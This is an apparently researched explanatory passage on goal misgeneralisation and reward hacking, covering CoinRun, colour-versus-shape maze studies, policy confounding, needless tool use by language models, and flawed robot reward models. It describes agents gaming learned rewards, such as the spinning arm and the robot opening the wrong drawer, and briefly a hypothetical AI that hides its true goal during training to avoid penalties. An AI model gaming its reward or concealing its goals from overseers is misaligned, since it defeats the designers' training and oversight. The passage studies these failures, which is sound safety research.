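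The agent on the five-by-five grid meets the second condition but may not meet the first. It always starts in the same cell, so it could score 1 by memorising four moves up and four moves right. If it started in the middle of the grid, the same moves would soon take it into a wall. That would be a capability failure, even though its behaviour from the usual starting cell looks exactly like the pursuit of a corner. (A later section describes a test for telling goal-directed behaviour from a fixed routine.)

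Even when both conditions hold, an agent may still learn the right goal. In CoinRun, an agent that looked for the coin would have done just as well in training as one that moved right. Which goal an agent learns depends on its *inductive biases*, the tendencies of its network and training algorithm to learn some patterns more easily than others.

The conditions are also easy to meet, because almost any realistic task needs varied training and complex environments contain many proxies. Goal misgeneralisation is therefore possible in most projects, but meeting the conditions doesn't show how likely it is.

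The first condition is compatible with the 2% result because the variety that makes the failure possible is different from the variety that prevents it. CoinRun's 100,000 training levels varied in layout, which taught the agent to run and jump well anywhere. But the coin was always at the end of the level, and only placing it elsewhere in some levels could teach the agent to look for it.

### Did the agent make a mistake?

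Some researchers object that in cases like CoinRun, the fault lies with the designers, who underspecified the task, rather than with the agent. Training never distinguished between reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level, so the agent could not have learned which one the designers wanted. These researchers therefore class the failure as reward misspecification.

John Wentworth made a general argument of this kind in the online post *"Inner Alignment Failures" Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures* (2020). The terms in the title are common in AI safety. Roughly, *outer alignment* means that the training objective captures what the designers want, and *inner alignment* means that the trained agent pursues that objective. Suppose an agent behaves badly after training. Wentworth argues that there are only two possibilities:

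- The agent's policy was the best possible one in training. Then the objective, together with the training environment, favoured a bad policy, so the designers chose the wrong thing to optimise.
- A better policy was available in training. Then the training algorithm failed to find it.

Wentworth's example is birth control. Evolution "trained" humans to reproduce in an environment without contraceptives, where wanting them would not have reduced reproduction. In the modern environment, it does. Wentworth counts this as a mismatch between the two environments and sees no need for a further kind of failure to explain it.

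Much of the objection is correct. Langosco and colleagues say that CoinRun and the maze are underspecified, and that failure is unavoidable if the agent's inductive biases don't match what the designers intended. The CoinRun agent performed well by the standard of its training. "Misgeneralisation" means only that it generalised in a way its designers did not want.

But it does not follow that the *reward* was underspecified. CoinRun's reward function gives 10 for the coin wherever it lies, so it was already correct in the test levels. The gap was in the training levels, which never included those cases. Wentworth treats the reward and the training environment as one thing. Researchers who replied to his post pointed out that this would make almost any failure in new conditions a failure of specification, because training can never include everything an agent will meet. Wentworth later added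 that much of the disagreement was about definitions, and that it was reasonable to separate the objective from errors of generalisation.

Separating the two faults is useful because they need different repairs. *Outer vs inner misalignment* (2022) suggests classifying a failure by its cause, and asking whether different rewards in training would have prevented it. In Boat Race, rewarding completed laps would have prevented the failure. In CoinRun, every reward the agent received was already correct, and a penalty for running to the right would punish the agent for taking the correct route.

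Underspecification also can't explain every case. In Monster Gridworld, another example from Shah and colleagues, the agent collects apples and can pick up shields that protect it from monsters. Agents trained on short attempts, when monsters were usually around, valued shields too highly in longer attempts, even after the monsters had gone. Yet their training contained enough information to distinguish the intended goal from the one they learned. The 2% calculation shows how this can happen, because a wrong goal that rarely reduces the reward may survive training that penalises it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues observed such failures in grid worlds when they trained agents in the standard way, on randomly drawn levels. Wentworth could put these cases under his second possibility, that the training algorithm failed to find the best policy, but all practical training algorithms are imperfect,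 so that possibility covers a great many agents.

Better feedback alone can't guarantee the right goal either. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove this for systems that people train to answer questions honestly. In one of their examples, an AI reads weather reports, and its developers can check its answers about temperature, rainfall and wind, which the reports include, but not about sunshine, which nobody measured. The AI might learn to report what it believes, or to give whatever answer the evaluators would mark as true. If the evaluators make no mistakes in training, both kinds of system earn the same reward, and they differ only on questions where the evaluators would be wrong. Friedl and colleagues show that no training method based only on feedback about behaviour can be certain to produce the honest system, even if all the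 feedback is correct. They do not show that the dishonest system is the more likely result.

Shah and colleagues describe a more worrying pair of systems. One does what its designers intend. The other has a different goal but behaves well during training because it knows the designers would penalise it for revealing that goal. A reward that depends only on behaviour in training would be the same for both.

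A wrong reward is not always as easy to distinguish from a wrongly learned goal as it is in CoinRun. Telling them apart requires knowing what the original reward would be in the new situation. In CoinRun, a program can compute this. But if the reward is a person's judgement and the situation is very different from anything in training, there may be several reasonable answers, as *Outer vs inner misalignment* points out. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that the two faults can also occur together, when designers specify a goal imperfectly and the agent then generalises badly from it.

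When the training reward fits several goals, a designer needs to know which one an agent is likely to learn. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines whether knowing how an agent was trained is enough to predict its behaviour in unfamiliar environments. It compares agents from more than 100 training procedures, testing each agent in over 250 such environments.

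## What decides which shortcut an agent learns?

In CoinRun, reaching the coin and running right earned the same reward in training, and the agent learned to run right. Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents tend to learn whichever goal is easier, either because it relies on simpler features or, as with the keys, because the agent gets feedback on it more often. *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a 2022 forum post, gives a reason why agents might learn simple goals. A simple goal takes fewer of a network's parameters to specify, so the other parameters can take almost any value. More settings of the network therefore produce the simple goal than a complicated one, which makes training more likely to end at a setting that produces the simple goal.

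The post offers this as a guess and reports no experiments. It also leaves open what counts as simple for a network, which may differ from what looks simple to a person.

### Colour or shape?

Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse to find a yellow diagonal line at a random place in a maze. They then tested it in mazes with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, so that it had to choose between the familiar colour and the familiar shape. In 102 trials, the mouse went to the yellow gem 89% of the time. (The count leaves out cases where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem.)

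Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents to find the cause. They first noticed a flaw in the original maze. The program shrank each image from 512 pixels a side to 64 before the agent received it, which made lines vanish about half the time but gems only about a fifth of the time. In a simpler maze without this flaw, most agents still chose the yellow gem over the red line. But many agents chose the line when it was green instead of red.

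They trace this to the way a computer stores colour. An image has three channels, which hold the amounts of red, green and blue light, and yellow is red plus green. An agent can therefore learn to find a yellow line from the red channel alone or from the green channel alone. On a black background, the test objects then look like this:

| Channel the agent relies on | Yellow gem | Red line | Green line |
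|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Visible | Visible | Invisible |
| Green | Visible | Invisible | Visible |

An agent that relies on the green channel cannot see a red line, so it goes to the yellow gem. When the line is green, the agent can see both objects, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek think that such agents then choose the line. On this account, the agent appears to prefer yellow partly because it cannot see the alternative, and it may still choose by shape when it can see both objects.

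The choice of channel seems to be a matter of luck. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents on a black background and changed only the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the training mazes. Given a choice between a red line and a green one, the agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference. This choice accounted for 56% of the variation in how strongly agents preferred the yellow gem to the red line, so the channel explains much of the behaviour but not all of it. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it may have learned the shape as well.

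Brown and Young (2026) found in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* that shape usually mattered more than colour. Their agents learned to reach a single object in an eight-by-eight maze. The object was a cross, diamond, plus or ring, in black, red or blue. In tests with two objects, an agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects. But an agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. The cross shape had the strongest influence of any feature and black the weakest, probably because the walls were black too.

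The two studies differ in several ways that could explain the opposite results. Brown and Young used a different network and larger images, with each cell 16 pixels wide. They also used different shapes and colours, and their results show that whether an agent chooses by shape or by colour can depend on which shape and which colour it has to choose between.

The colour channels may matter here too, although neither study tests this. The floor of Brown and Young's mazes can't be black, because the black walls and objects have to stand out against it. If the floor is white, a red cross and a blue cross look like the same dark cross in the green channel. An agent that relied on that channel could not tell the colours apart, so it would go by shape.

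### Earlier goals persist

A reply to the forum post suggested that the order in which a network learns things may matter more than how simple they are. Brown and Young tested the effect of order by training some agents twice. They trained 12 agents on one object each, for 3 million steps. They then trained copies of each agent for another 3 million steps on each of eight red or black objects, which gave 96 more agents and 108 in total. (They left out blue because the network has no built-in reason to treat it differently from red.)

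The tests used 24 objects, including shapes and a colour that no agent had trained on. Each agent made 100 attempts with each of the 276 possible pairs. An attempt ended when the agent reached either object or after 200 steps.

Training had never required the agents to choose between two such objects, so their choices could have been erratic. To check, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that the chance of choosing object A over object B depends only on the difference between their scores:

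P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

This requires the preferences to be consistent with one another. For example, if an agent chooses A over B three times as often as the reverse, and B over C twice as often, it must choose A over C six times as often, or about 86% of the time. Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs, and the scores correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.73% of the rest, excluding near-ties. This is an average over 298 agents, including another 190 that they trained partly in mazes with a second, irrelevant object. It shows that the preferences are coherent, but not that anyone could have predicted them from the training, because the scores come from the agents' observed choices.

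The preferences reflected both stages of training:

- **Old goals persisted.** An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, even though neither feature had earned it anything in the second stage.
- **Shared features blocked new ones.** An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross came to value red more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross.
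- **Order mattered when the two goals shared a feature.** Agents often valued crosses much less if the cross came second.

The blocking may occur because an agent that already heads for red objects will reach the red cross from the start of the second stage, so it has little to gain from learning about crosses. Some of the agents' scores did not drop when the new goal shared a feature with the old one.

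### Predicting preferences from the training history

Brown and Young also built a method, latent policy gradients, that predicts an agent's preferences from the list of objects it trained on. The method replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers and simulates how training would change those numbers.

1. The method describes each object by its features, such as "red" and "cross". Multiplying the ten numbers by a table of weights, called the saliency matrix, gives each feature a value. An object's value v is the sum of the values of its colour and its shape.
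2. These values give the chance of each outcome in a test. With objects a and b in the maze, the chance of reaching a first is e^(v_a) / (e^(v_a) + e^(v_b) + 1), where the 1 stands for reaching neither.
3. The method simulates the first stage of training by changing the ten numbers in 100 small steps. Each step increases p + τh(p), where p is the chance of reaching the goal object and h(p) is a measure of randomness that is highest at p = 0.5. Training stops having any effect when the goal's value reaches 1/τ.
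4. If there is a second stage, the simulation continues from the numbers that the first stage produced.
5. The final numbers predict the agent's choices in all 276 pairs.

The saliency matrix determines how quickly each feature gains value. It also lets training on one feature change the value of another. The matrix, τ and the starting value make up 57 settings, which Brown and Young tuned to fit the observed choices. All the agents share these settings.

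A simplified example shows how this produces the effects above. Suppose that training stops when the agent values the goal at 1.5, that every feature starts at 0, and that crosses gain value twice as fast as red or diamonds. (The fitted rates are roughly in this proportion.) An agent trained on a red cross then values red at 0.5 and crosses at 1. An agent trained on a red diamond values red and diamonds at 0.75 each. If this second agent then trains on a red cross, it already values the object at 0.75 because it is red. Only 0.75 remains to be learned, of which 0.25 goes to red and 0.5 to crosses.

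| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

In the second row, the agent keeps its earlier preference for diamonds and learns half as much about crosses as it would have from the red cross alone.

With the fitted settings, the method identified the preferred object in 87.71% of clear cases, or 79.03% when Brown and Young ignored attempts that reached neither object. The corresponding figures for a version that considered only the last stage of training were 77.28% and 71.69%. These figures come from the same agents that Brown and Young used to tune the settings. But when Brown and Young held out a quarter of the training procedures, the method's average error hardly rose, from 0.151 to 0.153, compared with 0.368 for guessing that all outcomes were equally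 likely. With settings tuned only on agents trained in one stage, the method also predicted outcomes for two-stage agents much better than guessing did.

A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, with an error of 0.153 on the full set of agents. Order therefore matters in particular cases but explains little of the overall variation. All the results come from one kind of network in one kind of maze, with a single random seed for each agent. The large number of related training procedures partly makes up for the single seeds, because a fluke in one agent is unlikely to recur across dozens of others.

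### Habits that an agent creates for itself

In these mazes, the researchers chose which features correlated with the reward. An agent can also create such a correlation through its own behaviour. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) call this *policy confounding* in *Bad Habits*.

One of their examples is a corridor with a key at the left end and a door at the right end. In a later version, the corridor has seven cells, numbered 0 to 6, and the agent starts in cell 2. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching the door with the key and nothing for reaching it without the key, and it loses 0.01 for each step. The agent can observe its position and whether it has the key.

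An agent that moves at random sometimes reaches the right end without the key, so it needs to check whether it has it. Once it has learned to fetch the key first, it always has the key by the time it reaches cell 3. The network can then choose actions from the agent's position alone, ignoring the information about the key, without losing any reward. If it does, an agent started in cell 6 without the key walks straight to the door and earns nothing.

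The agent's own routine links the key and the cell, whereas Langosco and colleagues put the coin and the wall together themselves. The link between the key and the cell breaks as soon as something forces the agent off its usual route.

Suau and colleagues tested this in three small grid worlds with two learning algorithms. PPO learns only from what the current policy has just done. Its score from unusual positions rose at first, along with its training score, but fell with further training as the agent settled into a routine. DQN, which also learns from a stored record of earlier behaviour, continued to do well. But in a maze where the agent had to remember a signal, DQN got worse too when the researchers cut its record from the last 100,000 steps to the last 10,000.

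Replacing 20% of the actions with random ones protected PPO in that maze, but this kind of noise was not always enough in the key-and-door corridor. This may be because the agent still rarely reaches cell 6 without a key, so it has little chance to learn what happens without one. In the later version of the corridor, even an agent that chooses the wrong action a fifth of the time has the key on 99.7% of its visits to that cell.

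### How the advantage function weakens a habit

Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, found that a common part of the training calculation can reduce policy confounding. Many algorithms strengthen each action in proportion to a number that measures how well it turned out. That number can be Q, the return that followed the action. It can also be the *advantage*,

A = Q − V

where V is the return the agent expects on average in its present situation. Researchers normally subtract V to make training less noisy.

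Suppose the network has begun to ignore the key and takes account only of its position. V is then an average over visits to cell 6 with and without the key. Suau calculated the numbers for agents that choose the best action with different probabilities:

| In cell 6 | Q | Advantage when the best action has probability 0.5 | Advantage when the best action has probability 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving right with the key | 1 | 0.305 | 0.006 |
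| Moving right without the key | 0 | −0.695 | −0.994 |

If training uses Q, each routine success strengthens "move right in cell 6" by the full amount, however often it has happened before, and the rare mistake doesn't weaken it because the mistake's Q is 0. With the advantage instead, routine successes soon have almost no effect, and the rare mistake strongly weakens moving right.

Suau proves that this holds in general. Let P be the probability of a particular combination of true situation and action, given what the network takes account of. The advantage then equals

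A = (1 − P) · (Q − Q′)

where Q′ is the average return of the alternatives. The more routine a combination becomes, the smaller the factor 1 − P.

With unlimited data, Q and the advantage would change the policy in exactly the same way, because the many small effects and the few large ones balance out. They differ in practice because each update uses a limited batch of experience, which may contain no visits to cell 6 without the key. As expected, larger batches helped the agents trained on Q in two of the three worlds, but they had little effect in the third.

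In all three worlds, agents trained on the advantage did well from unusual positions, while agents trained on Q did badly. PPO failed earlier even though it normally uses advantages. Suau attributes this to a step in most versions of PPO that rescales the advantages in each batch to a standard size, which removes the difference between routine and rare events. When he left out this step, PPO did well. He did not design any of these tests to resemble a realistic task, and he draws no conclusion about more complex tasks.

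### Needless web searches

Language models that use tools can also learn shortcuts. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 500 factual questions, which usually call for a web search, and 500 mathematics problems, which usually call for running Python code. The reward depended only on the final answer. In each experiment, they added an irrelevant cue to every training question of one kind, then tested the model on the other kind with and without the cue.

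One cue was a tag that looked like an entry in a web index. After training with this tag on the factual questions, the model searched the web on 40.1% of simple mathematics problems with the tag and 0.9% of those without it, a difference of 39.2 percentage points. On harder problems the difference was 19.9 points. A request to put the final answer between special tags also raised the search rate, by 9.5 points on the simple problems and 21.7 points on the harder ones.

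These searches can be hard to notice, because the model can ignore what it finds and still answer correctly. Accuracy on the simple problems was 83.0% with the web-index tag and 84.4% without it.

Yang and colleagues added cues that suggested programming, such as the header of a Python notebook, to the mathematics problems. These cues had no comparable effect, and the trained model did not start running Python needlessly on factual questions. During training, the model's accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while its accuracy on mathematics stayed between 45% and 50%. Yang and colleagues conclude that a model links a cue only to a tool it has learned to use reliably.

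Their results may reflect how much the models improved in each subject more than how good they were at it. On the separate test questions, the trained models scored about 55% on both kinds. The untrained model had already scored nearly 60% on the mathematics, but only about 25% on the factual questions. Training therefore brought no improvement in mathematics, so there may have been little new behaviour there for it to link to a cue.

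The meaning of the cue also mattered. When Yang and colleagues put the programming cues on the factual questions, needless searches rose by at most 3.5 points, even though the cues were as reliable as before and the model learned to search. A cue therefore seems to become a shortcut only if the model already associates it with the tool, an association it presumably learned from text.

They also varied how reliably one cue, the request about answer tags, went with factual questions:

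| Share of cued training questions that were factual | Extra searches, harder mathematics | Extra searches, simple mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21.7 points | 9.5 points |
| 90% | 12.1 | 9.0 |
| 80% | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 60% | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| 50% | 2.1 | 0.7 |

The effect largely disappears below 80%, but this is unlikely to be a general threshold. Each row comes from one training run, and all of them use the same cue. In CoinRun, moving the coin in only 2% of the training levels made a large difference. The two cases likely differ because an agent that runs past the coin loses the whole reward, whereas a model that searches needlessly often loses none. A few counterexamples therefore do little to discourage needless searches.

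Yang and colleagues therefore tried penalising the shortcut. Another language model judged whether each tool use was necessary, and each unnecessary use reduced the reward by 0.5, compared with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. The extra searches fell to 0.2 points or less for two of the cues and 0.3 for the other, with no loss of accuracy in mathematics. The published results for this reward cover only mathematics, where never searching is the right policy, so they don't show whether the penalty also discouraged searches that the model needed.

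### Random rewards and existing behaviour

A model's existing behaviour affects what it learns, and this is clearest when the reward contains no information. As mentioned earlier, *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported that random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's mathematics almost as much as correct rewards did. A random reward cannot favour right answers or any shortcut, so the direction of the change must come from the model or the training procedure.

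Shao and colleagues' explanation is clipping, which limits how much each update can change a word's probability. With a typical limit of 20%, a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, whereas a probability of 0.9 can rise to 1 without reaching the limit. Random pushes up and down therefore don't cancel out, and common behaviour becomes more common. In this model, one common behaviour was reasoning by writing computer code without running it, which rose in frequency from 65% to over 90% under spurious rewards. The same rewards often failed to help Llama and OLMo models. Shao and colleagues think this is because those models had no useful habit to amplify.

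Reasoning in code cannot be the whole explanation. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) later found that spurious rewards also helped a Llama model on two kinds of task, although the model almost never reasoned in code before or after training.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the original gains to contamination and tests this on newly generated calculations that the model could not have seen. Correct rewards consistently improved the model's performance on these, while random rewards left it unchanged or produced small, unstable gains. If contamination explains the original gains, the "habit" that random rewards strengthened on the old problems was partly the recall of memorised answers.

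Contamination doesn't explain everything either. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, obtained gains from random rewards on synthetic problems. They compared two versions of the same OLMo model, one from the end of its general training on web text and one from slightly later, after it had begun a stage with more task-focused data. They trained both on exactly the same set of answers, with the same random rewards, 16 times:

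| Source of the answers | Average gain, earlier version | Average gain, later version | Best final accuracy, earlier version | Best final accuracy, later version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | 0.6 points | 4.5 points | 9.5% | 80.0% |
| Later version | 2.9 | 13.7 | 14.0% | 57.0% |

The later version gained more even when both versions learned from identical material, with the same number of wrong answers rewarded. This is a problem for Chen and colleagues' explanation that stronger models gain because fewer of their wrong answers receive a reward by chance.

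The prompt mattered too. Mao and colleagues replaced the problems with random text but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. In the best of 32 runs, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they removed the instruction as well, accuracy never exceeded 23%. They conclude that training can bring out abilities that a model has but does not yet use, provided the prompt calls for them.

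The best runs make random rewards look more effective than they usually are. In one run, the later version rose from 13.5% to 80.0%, but the average gain with the same answers was only 4.5 points. Nobody could have identified the successful run without knowing the correct answers.

### How far can anyone predict a shortcut?

Predictions currently work better for a group of similar agents than for any one of them. Brown and Young's method comes closest, but it needs a list of the features that might matter and observations of many agents with the same network. Designers often have neither, and the feature that causes trouble may be one they never considered, such as a colour channel.

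Chance also limits what anyone can predict from a training procedure. The agents that split between the red line and the green line had all trained in the same way. Even a perfect theory of that procedure could have predicted only the proportions of the split, and not which agents would fall into each group, unless it accounted for the random seed.

Rare outcomes are even harder to detect. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, and only one navigated well but strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. If one agent in 512 behaves like this, a designer who trained 100 agents would have about an 82% chance of missing it. Training a large language model even a few times is usually too expensive, so its developers generally see only one of the outcomes their procedure could have produced.

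## What goes wrong when a robot's reward is learned from data?

A program can check whether an agent has reached a coin more easily than whether a robot has fed a person gently, so robotics researchers often use a reward model learned from data. This model can learn a spurious feature before the agent starts training, as in the grid task where calm water predicted success.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

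Choosing between two recorded attempts is often easier for people than giving demonstrations or numerical scores. To learn from such choices, a neural network gives a reward to every step, and an attempt's total, r, is the sum of those rewards. The *Bradley–Terry model*, which is equivalent to Brown and Young's formula for an agent's preferences, turns the totals of attempts A and B into the probability that the person prefers B:

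P(B over A) = e^r(B) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

Suppose A has a total of 1 and B has a total of 3. The probability that the person prefers B is then 20.1 / (2.7 + 20.1), or about 0.88. If the person instead chooses A, which had a probability of 0.12, training raises A's total and lowers B's. Over many comparisons, training adjusts the network's settings to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

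A choice between two attempts shows which was better but not why. If the parcel always lies in the same corner, the network can fit the choices by rewarding either the parcel or the corner. Reward models are usually tested on accuracy, the share of new pairs in which the preferred attempt gets the higher total reward. This test may not reveal which of the two the network has learned to reward, because the new pairs normally come from the same source as the training pairs.

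### Accurate reward models and failed tasks

The first systematic study of this problem was *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, by Tien, He and colleagues. They used three simulated tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to move its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings food on a spoon to a patient's mouth. In Itch Scratching, a robot scratches a spot on a person's arm.

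The researchers generated attempts of varying quality by making an expert policy act at random anywhere from none to all of the time. They recorded 324 attempts and compared each with every other, for a total of 52,326 pairs. A program that knew the true reward chose between the two attempts in each pair. The researchers then trained a policy on each learned reward for a million steps.

| Task | Accuracy on new pairs | Success, trained on the learned reward | Success, trained on the true reward |
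|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In Reacher, the failing policy earned a total learned reward of 45.0, while the successful one earned 3.4. The failures are therefore not explained by poor training of the policies. The failing policy scored high on the learned reward without succeeding at the task, which is reward hacking, even though the reward model was right about more than 96% of new pairs.

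The failing Reacher arm folded up and spun very fast. The reward model correctly ranked an arm that only folded up below one that reached the target. But speed was weakly correlated with reward in the training data, so the model also learned to reward speed slightly. This would seldom have changed how it ranked two recorded attempts. However, the agent spun much faster than the recorded arms, so its reward for speed became large.

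In Feeding, the reward model learned a penalty with the wrong sign for positions behind the mouth. Let d be the spoon's distance in front of the mouth in centimetres, with negative values behind it. The true reward penalises |d|. Most recorded attempts approached from the front, where d and |d| are the same, and the reward model learned to penalise d. For a spoon 10 centimetres behind the mouth, the correct penalty is 10, but the learned penalty is −10, which is a bonus. The robot therefore moved the spoon towards the patient's head and even behind it.

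The scratching robot turned the last section of its arm in circles near the itch because the reward model had learned to reward the movement of two joints.

### What made the reward models worse

Tien and colleagues tested which conditions mattered and found that more data helped, but not reliably. Increasing the number of pairs from 780 to 52,326 raised the success rate in Feeding from 5.7% to 60.3%, but only from 4.0% to 10.0% in Reacher and from 0% to 1.3% in Itch Scratching.

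*Distractor features* are inputs that have no effect on the true reward, such as the speed of Reacher's joints. Removing them from the reward model's input greatly improved the Reacher policies, and the policies did worse as the researchers left more of them in. Removing them did not help in Feeding, where the reward model had misused information that the robot needs, the position of the spoon relative to the mouth.

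Errors in the choices also led to worse policies. In one test, a simulated person chose between attempts according to the Bradley–Terry probabilities and so sometimes picked the worse one. Fewer than 3% of the labels were wrong, but the resulting policies did far worse than those trained on perfect labels. The reward models' accuracy did not show which policies would do badly. Some models that were right about 99.5% of held-out pairs produced worse policies than others that were right about 98.5%.

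Hidden features were more damaging still. When the reward model in Feeding could not observe the food, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled what was on it, and success fell from 97.3% to 4.0%. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time without observing the food. The information was therefore essential for learning the reward but unnecessary for doing the task. (The 97.3% is well above the 60.3% in the main experiment, so the results also depend a good deal on the set-up.)

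Itch Scratching remained unsolved even with more data, a larger reward model, perfect labels and no distractors. A scratch involves touching the right spot, moving the point of contact and not pressing too hard, so the reward model has to combine several measurements. It apparently learned simpler patterns instead. Performance rose sharply when the researchers added a ready-made input indicating whether the robot had just scratched.

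They also tried collecting new comparisons during training. In each of 50 rounds, they recorded ten attempts by the current policy, compared them with one another and with the old attempts, and updated both the reward model and the policy. The policies still performed poorly, even though the reward model's accuracy stayed high.

A reward model's accuracy can still help predict whether a policy trained on it will succeed. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, trained policies on reward models of varying quality in three simulated tasks and found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy on new attempts and the policy's success. Their reward models probably covered a wide range of accuracies, because they came from different stages of training and included one with no training for the task. The models in Tien and colleagues' comparison were all very accurate,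 at 98.5% versus 99.5%. Accuracy may therefore help tell bad reward models from decent ones, but not which decent ones are safe to optimise. The RoboReward policies had also already learned from demonstrations, which may have kept them closer to behaviour that the reward model could score accurately.

Preference learning does not always fail. In HalfCheetah, a simulated animal has to run, and the true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed. The reward model learned from 52,326 pairs correctly scored the expert policy above the policy trained on the learned reward. Tien and colleagues attribute this to the simplicity of the true reward.

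### Choosing comparisons more carefully

The calm-water task is one of six grid tasks that Chen, Toyer and Shkurti built for *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*. Three of the tasks use the water. In two others, the goal is in the same place in 90% of the training levels, and in the last, the agent has to fetch a key that is yellow in 90% of them. The test levels vary the goal's position and the key's colour.

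The researchers also proposed a method called IMPEC, which tries to learn more from each answer:

1. The reward model keeps track of how uncertain it is about its own settings.
2. The method picks the recorded attempt whose rank would reduce that uncertainty most.
3. A person compares this attempt with a few others, which fixes its place in a ranked list.
4. The method works out how the attempt compares with everything else on the list. For example, if it beats the third-best attempt, it must also beat the tenth.

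About five answers are enough to place a new attempt in a list of 30, and they imply how it compares with all 30.

With the same number of questions, IMPEC had a higher average return than ordinary preference learning on all six tasks. In the water task with a strip of lava, IMPEC averaged 17.7 and ordinary preference learning averaged 8.7. The evidence is fairly weak, because each task had only five runs per method and only one of the six differences was significant at the 5% level. In a larger comparison, 2 of 25 IMPEC runs failed, compared with 6 of 25 for ordinary preference learning (p = 0.08).

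Chen, Toyer and Shkurti estimate that the ordinary method needs ten times as much data as IMPEC to become equally consistent. That estimate counts only the 150 pairs IMPEC started with. Building its ranking took another 150 questions, so the saving in questions is about fivefold. IMPEC may also be sensitive to mistakes, since one wrong answer can put an attempt in the wrong place in the ranking and so produce many wrong comparisons.

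Another approach is to ask people why they prefer one attempt over another. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) adds a short written reason to each choice and reports significantly less reliance on distractors.

### Reward models for video

The reward models described so far received measurements such as positions and speeds, and each worked for a single task. Newer ones use camera images and a written instruction, so one model can serve many tasks. In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained such a model on over a million recordings, including attempts by 21 kinds of robot. It learned to estimate how far a task had progressed and to identify the better of two attempts. Some training examples showed a robot correctly doing a different task from the one in the instruction, and the model learned to give these no credit.

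Learned reward models can be very useful. In a test on a real robot, training with Robometer raised the success rate from 20% to 85% within 45 minutes. With RoboReward, the model from Lee and colleagues, the success rate reached 55%. Liang and colleagues found that RoboReward often gave top scores to the wrong behaviour, such as picking up the wrong object.

Other vision models make similar mistakes. Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, asked a general-purpose model whether a simulated robot had finished its task. In one task, the robot learned to collect more and more reward from the model without ever succeeding. In another, the model wrongly reported success in 26.1% of clips where the task was unfinished. The researchers had a second model rewrite the first model's instruction until it worked better on three demonstrations, which reduced the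 false reports in those clips to zero. With the revised instruction, the model missed 31.2% of real successes, but robots trained using that instruction still did better.

A designer who measured task success would soon notice a robot that never succeeds, but would find it harder to notice a robot learning something unwanted while its success rate rises.

### The robot that opened the wrong drawer

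In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied a simulated robot that had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 millimetres. The upper drawer was already partly open. They counted an attempt as a *wrong-object failure* if the robot failed the task and opened the upper drawer more than 20 millimetres further.

The robot used a *diffusion policy*, a network that starts from random noise and refines it into a short sequence of movements. After learning from demonstrations, it opened the middle drawer in 17.2% of attempts and the wrong one in 14.1%. The researchers then trained it further, using Robometer's estimate of the probability of success as the reward. Robometer based each estimate on eight frames from the attempt. For comparison, they trained copies of the same policy with a reward based on how far the middle drawer had actually opened. They used 5,040 attempts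 for each training run and tested each resulting policy on 512 more.

| Training reward | Runs | Change in success | Change in wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer's success estimate | 5 | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
| Robometer, as its developers recommend | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| RoboReward | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| True completion | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The +1.6 in the last row is within the margin of error, so training on true completion raised only success. Every run on a learned reward raised both measures. When Robometer is used as recommended, an attempt ends once the estimated probability of success exceeds 0.6. In a related set of attempts, this test accepted 89% of wrong-object failures but only 73% of real successes.

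The reward model did not reliably take account of *which* drawer the instruction named. When the researchers changed the instruction to ask for the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to attempts that opened the middle one. (A later section covers tests of this kind.)

### Why the usual checks passed

Before using a reward model, a designer would normally check that it separates successes from failures. A standard measure is the AUROC, the chance that a random success gets a higher score than a random failure. On the initial policy's attempts, the reward model Robometer had an AUROC of 0.850. When the only failures included were those involving the wrong object, its AUROC was 0.539, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

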